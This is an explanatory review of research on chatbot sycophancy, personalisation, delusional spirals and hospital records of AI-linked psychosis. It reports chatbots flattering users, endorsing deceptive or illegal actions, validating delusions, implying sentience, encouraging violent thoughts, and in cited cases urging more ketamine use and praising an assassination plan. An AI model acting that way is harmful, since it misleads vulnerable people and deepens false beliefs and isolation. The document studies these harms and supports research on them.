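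A summary that everyone sees can give a whole population the same blind spot, but it doesn't sort people by what they already believe. Personalisation could add that sorting, though these results don't establish that it does.

### The filter-bubble precedent

Earlier technology raised similar fears. In the 2010s the activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for the idea that personalised search results and feeds would hide opposing views. In their literature review, Sharma and colleagues describe how other researchers challenged this, arguing that people avoid opposing views less than the theory suggests, that some actively look for them, and that the huge choice online can make them easier to find. Predictions about hypercustomisation deserve similar caution, since they are also inferred from how a technology works.

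The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because an opposing view can appear more easily in a feed of other people's posts than in an answer written by one chatbot. But a chatbot can present the best case for the other side within seconds if the user asks.

Some experiments have used chatbots to do this. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that, in a preregistered study of American Democrats and Republicans, polarisation fell after conversations that defied partisan expectations, through disagreement from the participant's own side or agreement from the other. Conversations with chatbots have also reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But results on polarisation are mixed. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of 4,088 Americans, about 44% of those who discussed political issues or AI policy with a model said that it had changed their views.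 The researchers found no evidence that these conversations narrowed the gap between the parties, although organised deliberation among citizens had done so.

Chatbots can supply opposing views, but whether they do so in ordinary use depends partly on what users ask. In the first experiment by Sharma's team, most queries took no side, but those that did favoured the person's existing view more often than they went against it. The team also notes in its review that designs meant to increase exposure to other views often worked only for people already open to them.

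### Flattering advice after a quarrel

Friends and relatives can correct a person only while they are on speaking terms. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether flattering advice makes people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict.

They first tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On 2,000 Reddit posts of the kind Jain's team used, in which readers had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set that included deceptive and illegal ones. The main result is that models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero.

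The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The table compares those who got the flattering version with those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
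|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, with a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effect was smallest but still clear in the most realistic setting. Neither a warmer tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI-written made a significant difference. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person, 50% of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the criticised group. People also trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

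The main limitation is that Cheng's team had no neutral version for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. The experiments measured intentions shortly after the advice, so it is unknown how many relationships went unrepaired. They also did not test personalisation, because the models had no stored information about participants.

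### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral version. Three of the researchers also ran the experiments on warm models. In an experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. The effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

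The researchers then followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o in 12 sessions. The model was flattering with one group, neutral with another and challenging with the third. A fourth group had no AI conversations. Many topics involved a doubtful decision, such as ending a friendship, where easy approval might do harm.

People in the flattering group still preferred to ask those close to them for advice, but their preference for these people over the AI was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They also rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This measure was exploratory, although the researchers had listed it in advance. The flattering group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, with a gap of 0.13 points,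 compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They didn't feel significantly less understood by people than the neutral group did, so the gap was smaller because they felt better understood by the chatbot.

Flattery had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others. This is some evidence against displacement, but time is an incomplete measure. Someone could see friends as often as before but stop telling them about decisions the friends might disagree with.

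The 0.19-point drop in satisfaction is small. It reflects the effect of flattery, not of chatbot use itself, because the group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, and the satisfaction questions were in the weekly ones. The chatbot had no memory between sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that memory could strengthen these effects, but they didn't test it.

They also ran an experiment with 1,099 people. Compared with a neutral chatbot, a flattering one didn't make users blame the other person in a conflict more or make them worse at seeing that person's perspective. Blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise, but this result adds to the suspicion that criticism caused part of the difference Cheng's team found.

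Letting users choose their settings may not be enough to avoid flattery. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

### Five days with memory, a profile or neither

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested personalisation in a preregistered trial at Google DeepMind. The 992 participants all filled in a long survey about their lives and personalities, then spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days discussing relationships with a chatbot. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier sessions, a second group's received a profile based on the survey, and the control group's received no personal information.

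The table separates preregistered outcomes from exploratory ones. The exploratory results are less reliable because the researchers didn't adjust them for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Status | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Preregistered | None |
| Accepting impossible suggestions from the chatbot | Preregistered | None |
| Self-reported depth of disclosure | Preregistered | None |
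| Regret about sharing information or about decisions | Preregistered | None |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | Preregistered | None |
| Comfort asking human experts | Preregistered | Higher with survey profile |
| Comfort asking friends | Preregistered | Higher with survey profile, but not significantly |
| Accepting plausible suggestions | Exploratory | Higher with memory |
| Personal details counted in messages | Exploratory | Rose faster with memory |
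| Uptake of advice | Exploratory | Lower at first with memory or profile |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | Exploratory | Lower with memory or profile |
| Belief that seeking care from chatbots is acceptable | Exploratory | Lower with memory |
| Perceived competence, usefulness, appropriateness and creepiness | Exploratory | None |

People felt closer to the chatbot each day, equally in all three groups, so the cause seems to have been repeated use rather than personalisation. The personalised groups noticed the tailoring, so a failure to notice it doesn't explain the lack of difference. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which the DeepMind team cites, also found that access to past chats had no effect on social or emotional health, though it made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

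The result most relevant to isolation is that, after five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than at the start. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The difference between the survey and control groups was 0.30 points for experts ($q = 0.030$, where $q$ is a $P$ value adjusted for multiple tests) and 0.25 points for friends, which was not significant ($q = 0.073$). The outcome was preregistered, but the researchers replaced the planned separate analyses with a combined one.

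The chatbot with memory therefore didn't displace people any more than the same chatbot without it. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a bank of survey data comes across as a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation resembles a person and so competes with human advisers. The trial didn't test this explanation. It also had no group without a chatbot, so answering questions about relationships for a week might have caused the fall in comfort.

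The exploratory finding on advice also calls for caution, because the memory group took up less advice on the first day, before the system had any memories to use. However, that group's chatbot already had instructions on how to personalise, which may have changed its style.

The researchers had planned for about 1,140 participants, enough to reliably detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations. With 992, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as the one Ibrahim's team found on social satisfaction. It also covered only one topic, and the researchers prompted the chatbot not to infer anything beyond what people had stated.

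### What a field study would have to measure

Isolation depends on whether a correction would reach someone and get a fair hearing. Suppose a person with a false belief has several possible sources of correction, including friends, doctors, news sites and chatbots. If source $j$ raises the correction with probability $r_j$, the person gives it a fair hearing with probability $h_j$, and the sources act independently, the chance that at least one correction gets through is

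$$P(\text{correction}) = 1 - \prod_j (1 - r_j h_j)$$

If someone has four friends who each have an independent 30% chance of correcting a mistaken belief, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. Losing one friend as a source of advice lowers this only to 66%, but losing three lowers it to 30%. The average effect across all users could therefore look harmless even if a few people became much harder to correct.

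People with few friends therefore need particular attention. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* describes a study of 1,131 users of the companion platform Character.AI, 244 of whom donated their chats. Among people with smaller offline networks, heavier use was associated with lower well-being, especially if they mainly wanted companionship. This correlation may arise because lonely or unhappy people use companion chatbots more.

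A field study would need to follow people for months, starting before they become heavy users. Researchers could randomly switch memory on or off for volunteers and ask another group to use chatbots less. This would separate the effects of personalisation from those of chatbot use in general. They could then use chat logs to measure how often answers included a serious opposing view, and browsing records to see which sources people opened.

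Besides their hours of social contact, participants would have to record whom they consulted about important decisions, whether anyone disagreed, and what they would have done without the chatbot. Someone who asks it for advice at three in the morning may have had nobody else to ask, in which case the chatbot didn't displace anyone. To measure whether participants give other sources a fair hearing, researchers could have a friend, a doctor or a news article correct a mistaken belief, then compare how seriously people in each group took the correction.

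## How a false belief grows in conversation

A person becomes more confident in a false belief only if something adds real or apparent support for it, and a chatbot can do that in every reply. Losing every source of correction may not be enough. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising. The evidence on these spirals consists of a mathematical model, some simulated conversations, one closely related experiment and a large set of real chat logs. It gives good reason to think that an agreeable chatbot can strengthen a false belief, but it is much harder to show that one did so in a particular person.

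### Two people who spiralled

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using ChatGPT for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe and had to unplug his mind to escape. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

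Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, take both cases from press reports. They note that both men came to suspect the chatbot of flattering them but kept spiralling. We can't tell from such reports what would have happened to either man without a chatbot, but a formal model can show whether flattery is enough to produce a spiral under stated assumptions.

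### One user, one chatbot, one question

Chandra and colleagues imagine a user who follows the rules of probability perfectly and is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulations, "safe" is the true answer. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing at random in line with their current confidence. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
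2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and in one version it can make the fact up.
4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the chatbot picked impartially.

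A fact that suggests danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5). Hearing one therefore multiplies the user's odds on the false view by 1.5, and hearing a fact for the true view divides them by 1.5. From even odds, a surplus of $n$ facts for the false view gives

$$\frac{P(\text{false view})}{P(\text{true view})} = 1.5^{\,n}$$

Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Reaching it takes twelve net facts, since eleven give odds of about 86 to 1 and twelve give about 130 to 1. Chandra and colleagues call reaching this level of confidence in a false belief a catastrophic spiral, because someone that confident might act on it, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

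Now take a chatbot that always flatters but never lies. When the user voices the false view, it can find at least one supporting fact among its two with probability $1 - (3/5)^2 = 64\%$. An impartial chatbot would offer one 40% of the time. When the user voices the true view, the flattering chatbot reports a fact for the false view only if both facts point that way, which happens 16% of the time. For a user whose confidence in the false view is $p$, the chance that the next fact supports it is

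$$0.64\,p + 0.16\,(1 - p) = 0.16 + 0.48\,p$$

At even odds this comes to 40%, the same as for the impartial chatbot, so flattery has no average effect on someone completely undecided. The chance passes one half when $p$ reaches about 71%. A user passes that point if, by chance, they see three more facts favouring the false belief than favouring the truth, and from then on each new fact is more likely to deepen the error than to correct it. The same mechanism makes users who lean towards the truth more confident in it, so the simulated users tend to split into two camps.

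### Truthfulness and warnings in the simulations

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting. They varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They tried two remedies, making the chatbot truthful and warning the user that it might flatter. The table compares the rate of catastrophic spirals with the very low rate for an impartial chatbot.

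| Chatbot | User who trusts it | User who knows it may flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters and may invent facts | Higher even at 10% sycophantic replies, rising to 50% when all are | Much lower than for trusting users, but above the impartial rate when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
| Flatters with true facts only | Lower than with invented facts, but still above the impartial rate from 10% | Lower than for trusting users, but above the impartial rate from 20% |

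The 50% arises because a chatbot that always invents supporting facts gives the user no information about the world, so the user ends up on whichever side they happened to lean towards first. Random inventions also caused spirals among trusting users, but fewer at every level than flattering inventions did. Agreement therefore adds to the harm that false statements do alone.

A chatbot that states only truths can still reinforce a false belief by choosing which facts to report, though less effectively than one that can lie, because it sometimes has no supporting fact to offer. The model's settings imply that a chatbot that always flatters users but states only truths would bring roughly 15% of trusting users to 99% confidence in the false view, compared with under 1% for an impartial chatbot.

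Warnings help in a different way, by leading users to estimate how often the chatbot flatters and discount its replies accordingly. Constant flattery is easy to spot, so a moderate amount does more damage. Selected truths are harder to spot than inventions, and a chatbot that flattered with selected truths was more dangerous to warned users than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a prosecutor who can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows how prosecutors select evidence.

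The remaining danger to a warned user is small, though. If someone's assumptions about how their evidence arises are correct, the odds they give to a false view don't rise on average, so the chance that those odds ever grow 99-fold is at most 1 in 99. This limit applies to the warned user as an average over all the levels of flattery they consider possible at the start. The high rates occur among users with wrong assumptions about the chatbot, which makes the "ideal Bayesians" of the title a little misleading. Chandra and colleagues reply in effect that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

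Warnings would probably work less well on real users. The simulated user knows exactly how a flattering chatbot chooses its facts and can do the calculation, whereas Torres and Brooks had only a suspicion. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people who noticed flattery became sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

### What the model leaves out

The simulated user can't ask anyone else or end the conversation, and either would make a large difference. A doctor's advice that is ten times as likely to be given if vaccines are safe as if they are dangerous would cancel out nearly six of the chatbot's facts. A user who leaves after three questions can't collect twelve facts. Events can also contradict a belief. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) describes Micky Small, a ChatGPT user in Los Angeles who went to a beach for a sunset date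 with a fellow writer named Aven, but Aven never came.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It treats all facts as equally strong, but a real chatbot can write a long and fluent argument. People who enjoy being agreed with may also continue for more rounds.

The model also has no memory feature, and adding one could make a large difference. In the simulations, when the user voices doubt, the chatbot looks for facts on the other side, which can correct a false belief. If the chatbot instead followed a stored note saying that the user thinks vaccines are dangerous, it would look for facts supporting that view in every round, even when the user voiced doubt, and find one 64% of the time. A trusting user would gain a net 0.28 facts for that view per round on average and reach 99% confidence in it after about 43 rounds. A note that recorded the true view would have the opposite effect.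 Nobody has tested this on people, but the calculation shows how stored opinions could make an occasional spiral likely.

Chandra and colleagues are only partly right to present their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist. A stubborn person who gives little weight to anything a chatbot says would be safer than a perfect reasoner who trusts it.

### An experiment with number sequences

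In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a closely related theory on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. Someone who guesses "increasing by 2" learns little from 8-10-12, because it fits both the guess and the rule. The sequence 2-8-14 would show them that the guess is wrong.

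| Sequences that participants received | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples lost a lot of confidence, which was appropriate because most guesses were wrong. GPT-5.1 without special instructions had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. Its users found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, yet became slightly more confident. This supports the idea that well-chosen true examples can mislead.

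It is less clear that flattery was the cause. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the model may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. The gain in confidence was also small, and participants had little at stake in a number puzzle. Someone who believes they have disproved established physics has far more reason to resist correction, but probably also has friends who will object.

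### Amplification in both directions

In the model by Chandra and colleagues, the chatbot's tendency to flatter is fixed. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the chatbot changes along with the user. The title borrows a psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce the same delusion. A user voices a suspicion and the chatbot validates it. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and returns with a stronger version. Because the exchange stays in the chatbot's context, the stronger version also shapes its next reply.

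Users and chatbots both contribute to this loop. People favour information that fits what they believe, and they tend to attribute understanding to anything that converses well. Chatbots flatter users and take on roles that the conversation suggests, so if a user writes as if in a conspiracy thriller, the chatbot may play a fellow investigator.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both parts. The simulated user, whose level of paranoia varied with the instructions, had not been invited to a team lunch and wondered whether colleagues were excluding them. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Each side's rating predicted the other's next rating, after accounting for how paranoid the other already was, with coefficients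 of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

The user-to-chatbot coefficient is more informative, because a real chatbot model produced the chatbot's half of the conversation. The chatbot-to-user coefficient shows only that a language model playing a worried person becomes more worried when its partner does. The researchers also gave some of the chatbots paranoid personas from the start, reasoning that long conversations might produce such personas. The simulations therefore show how a loop would run once a chatbot has become paranoid, but not how often chatbots become paranoid.

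### Delusions that a user and a chatbot build together

People usually say that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it states something false, but the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that people can also hallucinate with one. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) builds on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend across a person and their tools. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook so heavily that it works as part of his memory.

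Osler replaces Otto's notebook with a chatbot with a memory of past conversations. If the chatbot adds an invented museum to his list of favourite places, Otto misremembers rather than just receiving a false statement, because the chatbot is part of how he remembers. When a false belief takes shape across the person and the system in this way, Osler calls it a distributed delusion.

The error can also start with the user. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with "Sarai", a companion chatbot on the app Replika. When he described himself as an assassin, it wrote that it was impressed, and it called his plan "very wise". Osler argues that Chail used Sarai as a tool for developing and recording his plan, but also treated it as somebody whose approval counted.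 A chatbot treated this way can make a delusion feel shared, which a notebook can't do.

People with delusions often don't act on them, and Osler speculates that this feeling of a shared reality may have helped Chail act on his. The case can't show whether this is true, because Chail had psychosis, with delusions and auditory hallucinations, and might have acted even without Sarai.

Osler argues more generally that a chatbot usually has only the user's word for what happens in the user's life. If a user says their mother is hiding an inheritance in a Swiss vault, the chatbot will probably suggest ways to recover the money. Better fact-checking won't fix this, because no database records whether the story is true.

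In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose the term "hyperpersonalised generation" for content that a chatbot fits to one person's ideas, history and emotional language. The chatbot adds new material as well as agreeing with the user. In one reported case, a user asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It praised his eye and claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. The praise alone could have made the reply sycophantic, but the claimed references also gave him new apparent evidence that was meaningful only to him.

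Augustin and colleagues think this may combine with sycophancy and with the chatbot's habit of copying a user's way of writing. They also point out that a human listener, unlike a chatbot, eventually gets tired or annoyed, and that one man with no previous mental illness reportedly spent over 300 hours with a chatbot. They call their account a hypothesis and write that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. They accept the comparison with folie à deux only as a metaphor, since a chatbot holds no beliefs and doesn't pass on a ready-made delusion.

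### The chat logs of 19 users

If these accounts are right, logs of real spirals should be full of validation and elaboration. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Many of these people came through a support group, the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

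The team read samples, defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviour, and used the model Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to every message. In a check of 560 decisions, the model agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time, and 116 of its 124 errors were false alarms. The table gives average rates across users and the number of flagged messages in the check that the raters confirmed.

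| What the message did | Share of that side's messages | Confirmed in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
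| User treated the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
| User endorsed a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figure for claims of sentience looks reliable, and such claims occurred in all but one of the logs. One chatbot wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." The figure for grand significance is probably much too high, because human raters rejected most of the flagged messages they saw. Moore and colleagues put the share of chatbot messages with some sign of sycophancy at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both totals include plain summaries of the user's words, which aren't sycophantic unless the user needed correcting.

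After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as they did from comparable points without such a message. Claims of sentience also predicted longer conversations. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

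This pattern fits the idea that intimacy keeps people talking, but it could equally mean that people who want a long romantic exchange steer the chatbot into one. The analysis adjusted for how far along a conversation was, but not for differences between users. Users who tend to flirt and also write at length could create the pattern even if neither habit causes the other.

When users in the logs expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases and discouraged them in a sixth. These rates come from only 82 messages, and only two users sent five or more of them.

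The biggest limitation is the choice of users. They came forward because they felt harmed, and the team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. There was no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Praise appeared in 65% of messages, but it may be just as common in harmless conversations with the same model. The study therefore describes what happened in these spirals without showing which features set them apart.

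Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It found that fewer than one in a thousand had severe "reality distortion potential", a category that includes confirming delusions. Users in that study built on beliefs the chatbot had validated and rarely asked it to test them.

### Who carries the delusion forward

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of 19 users from the same project to test two-way amplification directly. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not and estimated how earlier messages changed the odds that the next one would:

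$$\log\frac{P(\text{delusional})}{1 - P(\text{delusional})} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self}} + \beta_{\text{other}}\,z_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the starting level. Each $z$ rises when that side sends a delusional message, then fades, and each $\beta$ measures how strongly the corresponding $z$ counts. An influence of 1 on this scale multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table gives half-lives in messages sent by the side being influenced.

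| Influence | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life in messages | Average influence in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The statistical model fit clearly worse without the chatbot's influence on the user, which supports the idea that the two amplify each other. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest average influence, and once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

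Sycophancy, the usual explanation, accounts for why a chatbot follows the user into a false belief, but the chatbot's consistency with its own previous replies may do more to keep the belief going. Dohnány and colleagues describe chatbots as too quick to give way when users challenge them. This seems to conflict with the consistency explanation, but both can be true if users whose false beliefs are growing seldom challenge the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues conclude that safety tests should check whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids one.

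A new conversation should break this chain, unless the chatbot's memory carries over the old one. But Moore and colleagues describe users who devised rituals and coded messages to bring "their" chatbot back in each new chat. One pasted the same text into multiple conversations.

The statistics show that one thing predicts another, which doesn't prove that one causes the other. A long role-play would produce runs of delusional messages on both sides even if neither influenced the other. The labelling software also read the three preceding messages before judging each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look delusional too. A proper experiment would have to induce delusions in people, which would be unethical.

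### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when participants thought they were talking to a human, so the result doesn't seem to depend on special trust in machines.

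These trials used personal information to correct people. The chatbot received each participant's own reasons and chose facts that answered them. In the terms of Chandra and colleagues' model, it chose facts that were relevant to the user's error rather than facts that pleased the user. A chatbot can also choose facts that strengthen a false belief. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that participants were unsure about, and it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, though Chandra and colleagues' model suggests that carefully selected truths could still mislead some people.

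The setting also differed from a spiral in other ways. The researchers had given the chatbot a goal, and participants couldn't redirect it or switch to a more agreeable chatbot. Three rounds also gave the chatbot little time to build up a history of endorsing the belief, whereas the longest conversation in the logs ran to 5,067 messages.

The beliefs also differed. Popular conspiracy theories have public rebuttals that a model can draw on, but there are none for a particular user's belief that they have discovered a new branch of mathematics or woken a conscious being inside ChatGPT. A chatbot could check the mathematics, but for many claims about a user's private life it has only the user's account.

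Finally, most people who believe a conspiracy theory aren't delusional. A delusion by definition persists despite contrary evidence, and Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting one often doesn't work. The trials therefore give good reason to expect that a chatbot with accurate counterevidence could help while a mistaken belief is still open to argument, but they provide little evidence on whether the same conversation would help someone who has already reached the point Torres did.

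## What clinical records show about psychosis and mania

Hospital records cover everyone a clinic treated and include a medical history, so they help show how common harm from chatbots is and how many of the people harmed were already ill. Chat logs from people who felt harmed can't show either. The two main searches of hospital records found few patients whose illness seemed to have worsened through chatbot use. The larger search also suggests that chatbots more often aggravate a psychosis that has already begun than start one, though records alone can't prove that chatbot use had either effect.

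### Psychosis, mania and the first episode

A person with psychosis loses touch with reality. The main signs are delusions, hallucinations (such as hearing voices) and disordered thinking. Psychosis can occur in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression, and drugs, physical illness or lack of sleep can also trigger it. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy. Its symptoms include grandiose ideas and a reduced need for sleep, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Some people with mania also become psychotic.

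A person's first psychotic episode most often comes in their late teens or twenties. It usually builds up over weeks or months of odd experiences, poor sleep and growing suspicion. In Gavin's article *AI and psychosis*, the psychiatrist Stephan Taylor warns that chatbots may be especially risky for vulnerable people in this age range.

The psychologist Julia Sheffield, quoted in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), describes people in this early phase as "hungry for answers" about what they are starting to experience. Ordinary events can seem full of personal meaning, a symptom that psychiatrists call aberrant salience. Friends may find it strange if someone asks what a passing car's number plate means, but a chatbot will often suggest a meaning.

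Many people with delusions also jump to conclusions, which psychologists test with two jars of coloured beads. One jar holds 85 red beads and 15 blue, and the other holds the reverse. The tester draws beads from one hidden jar until the participant feels sure which jar it is, and many people with delusions decide after one or two beads. In the mathematical model of delusional spirals described earlier, a user needs a surplus of twelve facts for a false view to become 99% confident in it. Someone who treated 85% confidence as settled would need a surplus of five.

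Withdrawal from other people is an early sign of psychosis and a reason it goes unchallenged. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of published cases, cites a commentary by Keshavan and colleagues whose list of risk factors includes isolation, aberrant salience and a bias against evidence that contradicts a belief. These factors could plausibly increase exposure, but the hospital studies didn't measure them.

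### The Vanderbilt study

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Bergson, Sheffield and colleagues therefore searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. Their results appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026.

Лищук's Russian news article *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (2026) describes how researchers searched for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. That left 73 people aged 17 to 81, with a median age of 32. About two thirds were men. The researchers sorted the patients into three groups.

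| Group | Patients | In a first episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis: chatbot use made symptoms worse | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no record of chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The 28 patients with AI psychosis make up 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care at the centre, or about one in 7,700. Just over half of them had used ChatGPT.

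The team also classed each of the 28 cases by the chatbot's role, using four categories from a paper in *The Lancet* by the psychiatrist John Torous and colleagues. In 18 cases (64%) the chatbot was an amplifier, reinforcing distorted ideas the patient already had. In six (21%) it was the object of the delusion. It was a catalyst in only three cases, setting off symptoms in someone previously well. In one it was a co-author, building up a harmful story together with the patient.

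The chatbot was a catalyst in only three cases, so it had some other role in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes. This suggests that chatbots were not generally making healthy people ill, despite the high share of first episodes. A first episode can begin before the chatbot becomes involved, and the chatbot can then make it worse.

### What the comparison groups add

The second group matters because delusions often involve topics in the news, so someone may believe that an AI is controlling their thoughts without ever having used a chatbot. If AI psychosis were only ordinary psychosis with a topical subject, the 28 patients whose chatbot use had made them worse should closely resemble the 28 who only had delusions about AI. But the two groups differed in their share of first episodes ($P = 0.03$), which fits the idea that people in early psychosis are more vulnerable.

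Age could also explain some of this difference. Лищук reports that the AI psychosis patients were significantly younger, and young people are more likely both to use chatbots and to have a first episode. Doctors may also take a fuller history from a new patient, and so record chatbot use that they would miss in someone they had treated for years. Some patients in the second group may have used chatbots even though their records don't mention it. The groups didn't differ significantly in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts, but with so few patients the study could easily have missed real differences. The 61% figure is compatible with a true share of about 42% to 76%.

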